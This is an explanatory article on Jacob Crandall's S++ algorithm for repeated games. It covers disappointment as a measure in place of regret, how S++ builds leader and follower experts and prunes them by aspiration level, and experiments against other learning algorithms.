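# Jacob Crandall's S++ Algorithm for Repeated Games

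## The problem S++ addresses and how to score a player

S++ is an algorithm for playing repeated two-player games without prior information about the other player. Jacob Crandall, a computer scientist then at the Masdar Institute of Science and Technology in Abu Dhabi, outlined it in a short conference paper, *Learning in Real-Time in Repeated Games Using Experts* (2013), and described it in full in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014). S++ computes a set of strategies in advance, keeps those that could still earn a payoff target that it adjusts with experience, and continues using one that meets the target. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues added the exchange of messages with the other player and named the result S# in *Cooperating with Machines* (2017).

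Crandall's long-term aim is a player that learns to play near-optimally against any associate within a handful of interactions. The associate is the other player, who may be an opponent or a partner, a person or a machine. Learning algorithms were far from this in 2013. Crandall observed that they often needed thousands of moves even in simple games, and that those that learned quickly tended to settle on short-sighted play with low payoffs.

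Judging whether a player comes near this aim requires a measure of how well it has played. The usual measure, regret, can rank players in the wrong order when the associate reacts to what they do. The 2014 paper devotes much of its groundwork to arguing for a replacement.

### Repeated games and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for many rounds. Here, two players do not know in advance how many rounds they will play. In each round, both choose an action at the same time and receive a payoff. Crandall scales payoffs so that the highest in each game is 1 and the lowest is 0, and assumes at first that both players know the whole payoff table. A player does not know how its associate, the other player, chooses actions.

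The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Crandall's version the payoffs are as follows, with the player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Associate cooperates | Associate defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Player defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the associate does. A defector gets 1 instead of 0.6 if the associate cooperates, and 0.2 instead of 0 if the associate defects. Two players who both reason this way get 0.2 each when they could have had 0.6. When the game is repeated, a player's move can also change what the associate does later. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy that uses this effect, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so a defection lowers the defector's payoff in the next round.

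Two reference points help in judging payoffs. The maximin value is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the associate does. In this game it is 0.2, which a player secures by always defecting. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard account of what two players with different interests should agree on, is the pattern of joint play that maximises the product of both players' gains over their maximin values. Here the solution is mutual cooperation, which gives each player a gain of 0.4, for a product of 0.16. If the two take turns exploiting each other, each averages 0.5 and the product drops to 0.09. If the associate always cooperates while the player alternates between cooperating and defecting, the player averages 0.8 and the associate 0.3, for a product of 0.06.

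S++ is an expert algorithm, a method that repeatedly chooses which expert to follow. An expert is a complete strategy or learning rule that can dictate a player's moves, such as "always defect" or a program that analyzes the associate's behavior and computes a best reply. Crandall explains that this approach appeals to designers because each expert need only do well against some associates, and the algorithm must find the right one during play. Scoring an expert algorithm therefore means scoring its choices of expert.

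### Regret and disappointment

External regret is what the best expert would have earned against the associate's observed moves, minus what the player earned. Over T rounds,

$$R^T = \max_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u^t(\phi, a_{-}^t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} m(a^t).$$

Here Φ is the set of experts, $a_{-}^t$ is the associate's move in round t, $u^t$ is the payoff that expert φ would have expected in that round, and $m(a^t)$ is the payoff the player received. Dividing by T gives the average. A player has "no regret" if this average tends to zero or below as the game goes on, and several known algorithms have been proven to achieve this.

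Disappointment changes one term:

$$D^T = \max_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u^t(\phi, \pi_{-}^t(\phi)) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} m(a^t).$$

The formula for disappointment uses $\pi_{-}^t(\phi)$ in place of the associate's recorded move. This term is the way the associate would have played in round t if the player had followed φ from the start. Disappointment is thus what the player would have earned by following the best expert throughout, with the associate reacting to it, minus what the player earned.

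Crandall shows the difference with 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. The player has two experts, "always cooperate" and "always defect".

| Player's behaviour | Average payoff | Average regret | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |

The player who always cooperates faces 20 rounds of cooperation and averages 0.60 per round. "Always defect" would have earned 1 per round against those same 20 moves, so this player's average regret is 0.40. The player who always defects earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 19, for a total of 4.8, or 0.24 per round. No expert does better against one cooperation followed by 19 defections, so this player has zero regret despite earning less than half as much as the cooperator. Its disappointment is 0.36, because following "always cooperate"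 from the start would have averaged 0.60.

The benchmark is wrong because nobody could have earned 1 a round by always defecting against tit-for-tat. The cooperative moves in the record were replies to cooperation. De Farias and Megiddo had made this point with the same game in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. A player using a regret-minimising method learns to defect all the time, and would be sorry to find out later that the opponent had been playing tit-for-tat. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) pointed out that an algorithm can keep its regret low by finding an action that provokes the worst possible response and repeating it, since every alternative then looks equally bad.

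*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which any strategy that keeps external regret low earns almost nothing. If a player's last two actions were the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns 0 whatever it does next. The best strategy is to repeat one action forever and earn 1/2 each round. But in each round a switch would have earned 1, so this strategy's external regret grows without limit.

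Among ordinary learning algorithms, lower regret sometimes goes with higher payoffs, but a researcher cannot know beforehand when it will. Crandall ran six of these algorithms for 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against four different associates. Against three of the associates, the algorithms with lower regret tended to earn more. The fourth was S, an older aspiration-based algorithm from which S++ descends, and against it the algorithms with higher regret earned substantially more. In Chicken, where each player gains by standing firm but both do worst if neither yields, lower regret went with higher payoffs against only one of the four associates.

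Disappointment does not have this problem. Once the game, the associate, the number of rounds and the set of experts are fixed, the first term in the formula is the same however the player plays. The formula subtracts the player's payoffs from this constant, so of two algorithms facing the same associate, the one with less disappointment earned more. Crandall calls this property "payoff comparable". When the associate ignores what the player does, regret and disappointment are essentially the same.

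Even if ranking by disappointment is just ranking by payoff, the subtraction is useful because it puts different associates on one scale. In Chicken, a player can average at most 0.33 against Bully, a fixed strategy that holds out for the larger share. The same average would be poor against an associate that learns a best reply, because several experts eventually come close to 1 against it. Disappointment still depends on which experts the player has, so a player with a bad set can have no disappointment and still earn very little. A player can also beat its benchmark. In the 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperated 19 times and defected only in the last round would average 0.62 and have a disappointment of −0.02.

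De Farias and Megiddo had proposed a different repair, which Crandall calls experienced regret. It compares the player's average payoff with the best average that any expert delivered in the rounds when the player followed it. This requires no guess about unobserved reactions, but the benchmark depends on which experts the player tried. By Crandall's convention, an expert that the player never followed counts as zero, so "always cooperate" and "always defect" both have zero experienced regret against tit-for-tat. De Farias and Megiddo's own algorithm avoids this problem because it never completely stops trying any expert, and it follows each for longer and longer stretches so that the opponent has time to react. Even so, after 50,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against S, all the algorithms for which Crandall could compute experienced regret had low values, although their payoffs differed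 greatly.

The idea behind disappointment dates back to at least 2012, when Arora, Dekel and Tewari defined "policy regret" as the player's loss minus the loss it would have suffered had it played the best alternative sequence of actions, counting how the opponent would have reacted. In a footnote, Crandall says that disappointment captures the same notion and that he learned of work on policy regret after the journal had accepted his paper. His version extends the alternatives from fixed sequences to experts of any complexity, including ones that adapt. He calls this extension "somewhat trivial", which is accurate mathematically.

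The choice of benchmark matters a good deal in practice. Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both players use no-regret algorithms of a common, slowly changing kind, both also end up with low policy regret, measured against a benchmark that replaces only the player's last few moves with one fixed action. But Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such players drift to mutual defection and earn 0.2 each, while two players using tit-for-tat would earn 0.6 each. Policy regret would reveal this poor outcome if the benchmark included an expert able to draw the associate into cooperation over many rounds.

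The drawback of disappointment is that a player cannot compute it against an unknown associate, because the player does not know how the associate would have reacted to an expert the player did not follow. A player can compute its regret during the game, and many algorithms use regret to guide their play. Crandall accepts that disappointment is a tool for evaluating algorithms from outside and says it is unclear how a player could use it. A researcher who has the associate's program can rerun the game with each expert in turn, but this is not possible with a human associate.

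### What a player without disappointment would achieve

Suppose an expert algorithm could guarantee no disappointment. Crandall's Proposition 2.1 connects this to three requirements that Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham had set for learning in games, each up to a small margin ε:

- Safety: against any associate, the player averages at least its maximin value.
- Compatibility: in self-play, where both players use the same algorithm, each earns at least the payoff of some Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium beats for both players. (A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.)
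- Targeted optimality: against any member of a chosen class of associates, the player earns what a best response would earn.

According to the proposition, an algorithm with no disappointment meets all three requirements if, for each one, its set contains an expert that would meet it when always followed. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a player with no disappointment does at least as well as its best expert. If one expert always plays the maximin strategy, the player cannot average less than the maximin value. If another expert plays a best response to associates with short memories, the player does at least as well as that expert against such associates.

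Showing compatibility takes slightly more argument than Crandall gives. He suggests including Godfather as an expert, a strategy by Michael Littman and Peter Stone that offers the Nash bargaining solution and punishes departures from it. Two copies of Godfather do well together, but in self-play the expert algorithm faces a second copy of itself. The argument therefore also has to assume that this second copy would accept Godfather's offer because it has no disappointment either. That assumption seems safe in most games.

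The proposition splits the design of a player into two tasks. A designer can write a separate expert for each desirable trait, and such experts are not hard to find. The remaining difficulty is choosing among them.

### Why no player can guarantee it

Proposition 2.2 shows that no expert algorithm can guarantee an average disappointment below 1 minus the maximin value against an unknown associate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this bound is 0.8.

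Crandall adapted the proof from an example by de Farias and Megiddo. The associate has a secret sequence of 100 moves and cooperates for the first 100 rounds. If the player's moves in those rounds match the sequence exactly, the associate cooperates forever; otherwise it defects forever. One of the player's experts plays this exact sequence and then defects from round 101 onwards. In a long game, that expert averages close to 1 per round. A player who does not know the sequence has no reason to follow it, and cannot learn it from the first 100 rounds because the associate cooperates throughout. Guessing at random succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If the player makes any wrong move in the first 100 rounds, it can get at most 0.2 per round from then on.

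The proposition is worded for repeated games in general, but the proof uses one Prisoner's Dilemma and one specially supplied expert. The shortfall of 0.8 depends on having an expert that passes the test, because the benchmark would be lower without one. The impossibility itself doesn't depend on such an expert, since Arora and colleagues proved a similar result using only constant actions as the benchmark. Their adversary looks at the player's first action and, if it is a particular one, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. Every player has a positive probability of starting with some action, so for any player there is an adversary of this kind that does lasting damage.

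Few people or programs decide everything on a single early move and never relent, so Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, excluded such associates. They considered only "open-ended" partners, against whom a player who commits to an expert after any history of play will in the long run average the same payoff as if it had followed that expert from the beginning. They proved that even with these partners, no learning algorithm can guarantee zero "adaptive regret", which is in essence average disappointment over an infinitely long game.

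Their game is simple coordination. The player and its partner each have N actions, and the player earns 1 if both pick the same one and 0 otherwise. If the player eventually settles on one action, the partner can play at random until the player has almost certainly settled, then play only the action the player was least likely to settle on. The player keeps earning about 1/N because it no longer tries the action that would earn 1. If the player never stops switching, the partner can work out how long the player is likely to stay with its current action, play at random for that long, and start matching it only afterwards. The player could earn 1 with any action by staying with it long enough, but it always switches before the matching starts.

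Some algorithms may do either, so Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two arguments to cover them. With N actions, where N is at least three, they can force a loss arbitrarily close to ½((N−2)/N)². This value is only about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

This is a stronger obstacle than Crandall's in one respect, because the partner always leaves a way to reach a good outcome. But the theorem does not cover games with two actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner's strategy is also built around the particular algorithm it faces, which few real associates could know. For algorithms that may or may not settle, there may be no computer program that can carry out the partner's strategy. It was an open question in the 2022 paper whether some computable algorithm can succeed against all computable open-ended partners.

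### Associates against whom guarantees survive

Both impossibility results depend on allowing almost any associate, and positive results are possible for narrower classes. De Farias and Megiddo proved that their algorithm eventually earns as much as the best expert if the associate is "flexible", meaning that an expert's average payoff converges at a steady rate to a value that does not depend on earlier play. A player can then trust what it has seen after a trial of some fixed length. But this condition excludes some ordinary learners. Loftin and Oliehoek give the example of fictitious play, a classic method that plays the best reply to the frequencies of the other side's past moves. If a player has spent 1,000 rounds on one action, it may need about 1,000 rounds of another before such an associate responds, so no fixed trial is long enough.

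Another way to narrow the class is to limit the associate's memory. Arora and colleagues showed that if an associate's behaviour depends only on the player's last few actions, the player can repeat each action for a while, let the reactions settle, and feed the average result to a standard algorithm. Policy regret then grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average per round tends to zero, but slowly. With two actions and an associate that remembers one move, the leading term of their bound is still about 0.4 a round after 1,000 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a guarantee is almost useless to a player that has to succeed within tens of rounds.

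Short memory is also less restrictive if the associate can remember its own moves. The rule "cooperate if both of us cooperated in the last round, otherwise defect" looks back only one round, yet after a single defection it defects forever, because its own last move was always a defection. Liu and colleagues identify this passing of information through actions as a reason why low regret can be unattainable even with a memory of one round. They require the influence of past play to fade quickly. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, reached a related condition for games that move between states. Efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unbounded memory or changes its rule over time, and possible if its memory is bounded, its rule is fixed and it responds similarly to similar strategies.

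The difficulty remains even when a partner is willing to cooperate. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies groups of capable learners who cooperate well with one another. A newcomer can still fail with them because the group may rely on an arbitrary convention, such as an opening series of moves that works like a handshake. The paper's remedy is to let the newcomer first watch members of the group play each other, but a player meeting an unknown associate cannot do this.

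Crandall narrowed the class differently, to the associates a player is likely to meet. The 2014 paper targets the kinds of algorithm researchers had already published: fixed strategies, reinforcement learners (programs that adjust their play by trial and error) and other expert algorithms. An algorithm's score for a given set of these associates is its highest average disappointment against any one of them, measured chiefly over the first 1,000 rounds. Crandall considered a theoretical treatment of this target extremely challenging and did not attempt one. The case for S++ therefore rests on experiments, and a low score is evidence that an algorithm does well against the associates in the set and others that behave like them.

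## How S++ builds its strategies and chooses among them

Before the first round, S++ computes a set of experts from the payoff table. During the game, it repeatedly chooses one of these experts and follows it for a few rounds. It has to find a good expert quickly because it earns little while trying out experts that do not suit the other player.

### Leaders and followers

The experts are either leaders or followers, terms used in Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2002). A follower estimates how the other player behaves and plays a best response. A leader assumes that the other player is a follower and uses rewards and threats to make a particular pattern of play the follower's best response.

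Littman and Stone's experiments show that a leader's threats can teach a follower to cooperate, but only if the follower remembers enough to learn from them. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Two followers that learned by trial and error averaged about 1.2 each late in the game. A follower that remembered its own last move averaged 2.95 against a leader playing tit-for-tat. A follower with no memory averaged only 1.38 against the same leader, because it could not connect a punishment with the move that had provoked it.

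Every leader that S++ computes, and most of its followers, aim at a target solution, which is a pattern of joint play that the two players repeat. Crandall allows only patterns of one or two joint actions, since few associates would recognise a longer one within tens of rounds. A pattern must also be enforceable, meaning that the player has some strategy against which the associate does best by playing its part. Finally, it must give each player at least its maximin value. (The paper says "exceeds", but its own list for the Prisoner's Dilemma includes mutual defection, which pays exactly the maximin value of 0.2.)

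The Prisoner's Dilemma has ten patterns of one or two joint actions. Four of them give one player less than 0.2, so six remain. In the table below, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the player's move comes first, so DC means the player defects while the associate cooperates.

| Target solution | Player's average | Associate's average | Leader? | Follower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, then DC | 0.80 | 0.30 | No | Yes |
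| CC | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| DC, then CD | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| CC, then DD | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| CC, then CD | 0.30 | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| DD | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |

Two more followers have no target. One plays a best response to the associate's observed habits, and the other plays the maximin strategy. S++ therefore has four leaders and eight followers in this game.

Two of the patterns have no leader because S++ builds a leader for a pattern only if an associate that remembers just the last joint action could learn to comply. The number of patterns grows quickly with the size of the game. Crandall counted between 18 and 187 patterns in 50 random games with five actions per player.

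### How a leader punishes

A leader keeps a running score of how much the associate has gained by departing from the target. Crandall calls this score guilt. It starts at zero and stays there while the associate plays its part. Otherwise, the leader updates it after each round:

$$g^{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; g^t + m_{-}(a^t) - v_{-} + \delta^t\right).$$

Here $m_{-}(a^t)$ is the associate's payoff in round t, and $v_{-}$ is the average payoff that the target would give it. The addition $\delta^t$ is 0.1 if guilt was zero and 0 otherwise, so the leader also punishes a departure that only breaks even. The leader plays its part of the target while guilt is zero and an attack policy while guilt is positive. The attack policy minimizes the most the associate can earn, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting.

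Suppose a leader offers mutual cooperation and the associate defects once. The associate earns 1 instead of 0.6, so its guilt rises to 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the leader defects in the next round. If the associate then cooperates, it earns 0 and its guilt returns to zero. Its total over the two rounds is 1, compared with 1.2 if it had complied. If it keeps defecting, the punishment lasts two rounds, and it earns 1.4 over three rounds instead of 1.8.

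The formula also makes leaders forgiving. Against an associate that always defects, this leader would cooperate in every third round and average about 0.13, less than the maximin value, so S++ needs a way to abandon a leader whose offer the associate keeps refusing.

Bully and Godfather are two of the leaders that S++ builds. Bully offers whichever of the leaders' targets pays the player most, and Godfather offers the one that the Nash bargaining criterion selects. In Chicken, Bully's target pays the player 1, while Godfather's pays each player 0.84. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both targets are mutual cooperation, so the two strategies are the same. Littman and Stone's original Bully is a different, simpler strategy that repeats one action, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is defection.

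### How the followers work

The best-response follower counts how often the associate has made each move after each joint action. It treats these frequencies as the associate's strategy and computes the reply with the highest expected future payoff, discounting each later round by a factor of 0.95.

A follower with a target assumes the associate is leading towards that target. It plays its part unconditionally and never punishes. If the last joint action was not in the pattern, it picks one of the pattern's joint actions at random and plays its part in it. The maximin follower assumes the associate is trying to exploit it, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it always defects.

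To see whether the set was good enough, Crandall ran each expert alone for 1,000 rounds in four games. The associates were Bully, S and a reinforcement learner that remembers the last joint action. At least one expert did well in every case. Against S in Chicken, the expert that was best after 1,000 rounds was not the best after 100, because S learned to accept its offer only after many rounds of the same behaviour. A player who judges experts by short trials would probably miss that expert.

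### Potentials

S++ does not start by sampling every expert. It first estimates each expert's potential, the payoff the expert could earn if things go well:

- A leader's potential is what it would earn if the associate played a best response to it. The four leaders in the Prisoner's Dilemma have potentials of 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20.
- A target follower's potential is the player's payoff from the target, as long as the associate's recent moves are consistent with a leader offering that target. Otherwise it is zero.
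- The best-response follower's potential is the payoff it predicts against its current model of the associate.
- The maximin follower's potential is the maximin value.

To decide which targets are still plausible, S++ finds the last round in which the associate changed its reply to some joint action. It ignores earlier rounds because the associate may have changed its strategy then, and older moves could be misleading. The remaining record is often incomplete, so S++ treats a target as plausible until a move contradicts it.

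### Aspiration levels and the S algorithm

S++ compares potentials with an aspiration level, a running expectation of payoff. The idea comes from work on "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for searching until an option is good enough. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) studied two satisficing players in repeated games where each has two actions, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player changes its action only if its last payoff fell below its aspiration level, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The level moves towards the payoffs the player receives, apart from occasional random disturbances. The researchers proved that if the level moves slowly enough and disturbances are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

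*Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) extended the method to more players and actions. In their version, a dissatisfied player picks its next action at random, so it doesn't need to know the payoff table or what the others did. If aspirations start high and fall slowly, mutual cooperation is usually the first outcome that satisfies everyone.

The version of S in Crandall's paper applies this rule to experts instead of single actions. It starts with an aspiration level of 1 and a randomly chosen expert. After following an expert for τ rounds with an average payoff of $\bar r$, it updates its aspiration level α and keeps the same expert with probability

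$$\min\left(1,\; (\bar r/\alpha)^{\tau}\right).$$

S always keeps an expert that meets the aspiration level. If an expert falls short, S keeps it with a probability that drops as the shortfall grows, and otherwise draws an expert at random. For example, if the level is 0.70 and the expert averaged 0.60 over two rounds, S keeps it with a probability of about 0.73. If the expert averaged 0.20 over those rounds, the probability is about 0.08. Crandall's appendix describes the formula as the probability of switching, but the equation gives the probability of keeping the expert. The description cannot be right, because it would make S more likely to keep experts that performed worse.

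In S, the aspiration level affects only whether the player keeps its current expert, and a dissatisfied player may draw any expert. Crandall's S++ also uses the level to prune the set of experts the player may draw from. This pruning step is separate from S, and Crandall combined it with three other expert algorithms as well.

### The selection loop

The main procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the potential of every expert, and set the aspiration level α to the highest.
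2. Form the reduced set, which contains every expert whose potential is at least α.
3. Let S choose from the reduced set. The first choice is random. After that, S keeps the current expert with the probability given above, or draws at random from the reduced set.
4. Follow the chosen expert until a joint action recurs.
5. Update the aspiration level, where τ is the number of rounds just played, $\bar r$ is the average payoff in them and λ is 0.99:

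$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda^{\tau}\alpha + (1-\lambda^{\tau})\,\bar r.$$

6. Recompute the potentials and return to step 2.

In step 3, S can keep an expert only if that expert is still in the reduced set. In step 4, S records each joint action and ends the expert's turn when one repeats. It then clears the record except for the latest joint action, so if the players settle into one joint action, S reconsiders its choice of expert every round. With four possible joint actions, the first turn lasts at most five rounds and each later turn at most four.

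The learning rate λ makes the aspiration level move slowly. After a single round, the new level is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the payoff just received. The level starts high, so the player considers experts with lower potential payoffs only after its own payoffs have pulled the level down.

### An illustration in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The following illustrative figures are calculated from the equations, not taken from Crandall's experiments. Leaving aside the best-response expert, the highest starting potential is 0.80, from the follower whose target lets the player exploit the associate in every other round. The best-response expert's first potential depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigns to the associate's moves before it has any to count. If the prior made cooperation and defection equally likely, the expert's potential would be 0.60, from defecting, and the starting level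 would still be 0.80. If the prior were constant cooperation, its potential would be 1.

Suppose the aspiration level starts at 0.80 and both players defect in every round, so that the player always earns 0.20. After n rounds, the level is

$$0.20 + 0.60 \times 0.99^{n}.$$

It first drops to 0.60 or below after 41 rounds, which is when the leader offering mutual cooperation first qualifies. The leader offering to take turns would qualify after 69 rounds, and the one offering to alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection after 110.

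Forty-one rounds is a long wait for an algorithm meant to succeed within a handful of interactions. With λ at 0.95, it would be eight rounds. But if the aspiration level falls faster, experts that aim for high payoffs have less time to win the associate over, and the player may settle for too little. Crandall and Goodrich (2004) proved a version of this trade-off for S when it chooses among single actions, in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*. In most games, copies of S playing each other can be made almost certain to reach an outcome that no alternative improves for everyone by more than a small margin, but the guarantee requires λ close to 1. The proof does not cover S++, which chooses among experts.

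### The fallback expert and the overrides

The reduced set can be empty. In the illustration, the associate's moves may rule out the ambitious followers while the aspiration level is still too high for any leader. S++ then uses the best-response follower until another expert qualifies.

Two further rules can replace the reduced set with a single expert. One, the best-response override, corrects for S's tendency to stop searching once an expert is good enough. Crandall found that S never learned to play a best response against an associate that moved at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although three other expert algorithms eventually did. S++ therefore follows the best-response expert whenever that expert is in the reduced set and its past average payoff is at least as high as every other expert's in the set.

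Each expert's recorded average starts at 1, the highest possible payoff, so an untried best-response expert passes this test as soon as it enters the reduced set. Once the best-response expert's average has dropped below 1, any untried expert in the set blocks the override until S++ has followed that untried expert.

The printed formula for these averages probably has its two weights swapped. As printed, it gives the newest payoff a weight of 0.98 once an expert has had 50 rounds, so the average would reflect little beyond the last round. With the weights exchanged, the formula gives an ordinary average for the first 50 rounds. After that, each new payoff gets a weight of 0.02 and older payoffs gradually count for less. This corrected version is probably the better one to implement.

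The safety override protects the player's long-run average payoff. It is needed because the original form of S cannot guarantee the maximin value in every game, as Crandall and Goodrich (2008) showed in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*. If the player's total payoff ever falls more than 100 points below the maximin value times the number of rounds played, S++ follows the maximin expert for the rest of the game.

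Crandall took this rule from an earlier algorithm, M-Qubed. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) proved that M-Qubed is safe. The loss before the switch is limited, and maximin play adds no expected loss afterwards, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

This guarantee gives little protection in a short game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player can fall short of the maximin value by at most 0.2 per round, so even a player that earns nothing needs more than 500 rounds for its shortfall to exceed 100 points. After 1,000 rounds, the rule would still allow an average payoff of about 0.1, half the maximin value. In a game of tens or hundreds of rounds, the player must rely on its ordinary choice of experts to avoid exploitation.

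### What Crandall proved about the reduced set

When it prunes, S++ may exclude the expert that would have done best. Proposition 5.1 addresses this risk. It assumes that the threshold for entering the reduced set is the lowest aspiration level so far, and that each expert's potential is at least as high as the best average it could ever earn. Under these conditions, either the player's long-run average payoff is at least the best expert's potential, or the best expert eventually enters the reduced set and stays there, or both.

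The aspiration level is a fading average of the player's payoffs, so if those payoffs remain below the best expert's potential, the level must eventually fall below it too. The lowest level so far can never rise, so that expert then remains eligible.

The version that Crandall tested meets neither condition. It uses the current aspiration level as the threshold, so an expert can drop out again when payoffs improve. This helps in practice because a player who has reached mutual cooperation stops considering experts that could earn only 0.20. Crandall reports that both thresholds gave similar results in practice. He and his colleagues also used the current level when they restated the algorithm in 2017.

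An expert's potential is also not always an upper bound on what it can earn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin expert has a potential of 0.20, but it would earn 1 per round against an associate that always cooperates. A few unexpected moves can reduce a target follower's potential to zero, even if the associate would later have accepted the target.

Even when the conditions hold, the proposition guarantees only that the best expert becomes available. S may settle on another expert and never try the best one, or it may try the best one and switch away before the associate has time to respond.

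## Testing S++ against algorithms and people

S++ differs from S mainly in that it prunes experts whose potential falls below the aspiration level. In the first experiment of the 2014 paper, Crandall tested whether pruning also helps other expert algorithms. He added pruning and the two overrides to S, Exp3, UCB1 and EEE, producing S++, Exp3++, UCB1++ and EEE++. Exp3 and UCB1 come from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines, and both have proven limits on their regret. EEE, by de Farias and Megiddo, usually follows the expert with the best record but occasionally tries another at random. All eight algorithms drew on the same experts, so the test compares only how they choose among them.

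### Four algorithms with and without pruning

Each algorithm played ten games against twelve associates, with 50 trials of every combination. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Battle of the Sexes and Shapley's Game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Four associates used fixed strategies: Bully, Godfather, always taking the first action, and moving at random. Four were reinforcement learners, and the other four were the unpruned expert algorithms. Crandall set every algorithm's parameters to do well in the first 1,000 rounds without harming its later play, which made comparing early results fairer to the older methods.

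Without pruning, S generally had the lowest disappointment and Exp3 had the highest against every associate. None of the four did well against the reinforcement learners within 1,000 rounds. Their average disappointment rose over the first 50 to 200 rounds, then fell slowly or levelled off. Against Exp3 it was still rising at round 1,000.

With pruning, each of the four algorithms had an average disappointment below 0.05 across all games and associates by round 1,000. Their highest disappointment against any single associate, which Crandall mainly aimed to reduce, also fell substantially. In self-play, each pruned algorithm earned more than its original version. Crandall's 2013 conference paper reported a similar test against 17 algorithms, in which S++ was the best of the four and learned effective strategies within tens of moves.

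The pruned algorithms also kept their advantage when Crandall extended the games to 50,000 rounds. UCB1 was by then the best unpruned algorithm, but all four pruned ones still had substantially higher average payoffs.

The one exception was the first 100 rounds against Bully, when EEE++ did worse than plain EEE. The best reply to Bully is often to accept the smaller share, and experts that do so have low potential. In Chicken, yielding to Bully earns 0.33, but the aspiration level starts at 1 and would take 111 rounds to fall to 0.33 even if the player earned nothing. EEE can try a yielding expert at any time, while EEE++ has to work through experts with higher potential first. Once the best expert qualified, the disappointment of EEE++ dropped quickly.

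Crandall also ran the pruned algorithms without the overrides, which send the player to the best-response or maximin expert under certain conditions. The overrides usually lowered the highest disappointment only slightly, and in many games they never took effect, so most of the improvement came from pruning. The overrides did make a large difference in a few cases, such as S against fixed strategies.

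Crandall's explanation is that an unpruned algorithm changes its behaviour too often in the early rounds. In his implementation, Exp3, UCB1 and EEE follow each expert for four rounds in a two-action game, so one pass through the twelve experts of the Prisoner's Dilemma takes 48 rounds. Many of those rounds go to poor experts. The frequent changes also make the player look incoherent to an associate trying to learn how to respond. A pruned algorithm switches among fewer experts, so an associate can more easily model it and settle into a compromise.

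This explanation is plausible, but it combines two effects that the experiment did not separate. An associate that moves at random cannot benefit from a more predictable partner, so pruning must help against it by wasting fewer rounds. The gains were larger against associates that learn, as one would expect if predictability also matters, but the unpruned algorithms had more room to improve against those associates.

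### Eight algorithms in random games

Crandall next entered S++ and EEE++ in a round-robin tournament with six algorithms from the literature. Two were the leaders Bully and Godfather, which have a good strategy from the first round. M-Qubed, a reinforcement learner, had the best long-run results in several earlier comparisons. BR1 is a simpler reinforcement learner that estimates the associate's habits and plays a best response to them. The last two were versions of Manipulator, an algorithm based on work by Powers and Shoham. It follows either Bully or Godfather for 150 rounds, switches to BR1 if its payoffs are lower than expected, and can later switch to the maximin strategy.

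Every algorithm played itself and the other seven in 50 randomly generated games with three actions per player. Each game lasted 50,000 rounds. Random games guard against the possibility that Crandall had fitted S++ to the ten games in the first test.

Over the first 100 rounds, Godfather and the Manipulator that begins with it, which are the same strategy at that stage, had the highest average payoff. S++ was slightly behind, but not statistically significantly (p = 0.194), while EEE++ was significantly behind (p = 0.004). The small gap suggests that S++ lost little by having to search for a strategy that Godfather used from the start, though a non-significant difference does not prove that the two algorithms are equal.

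By round 1,000, S++ had a significantly higher average than each of the six older algorithms (p < 0.010). S++ and EEE++ did not differ significantly. In the last 1,000 rounds, both matched M-Qubed, which is strong in the long run but often takes many rounds to learn. Margins in such a tournament are likely to be small because random games separate algorithms less than hand-picked ones do. Crandall cites an earlier comparison of 16 algorithms in which the best and worst average payoffs differed by only 0.07.

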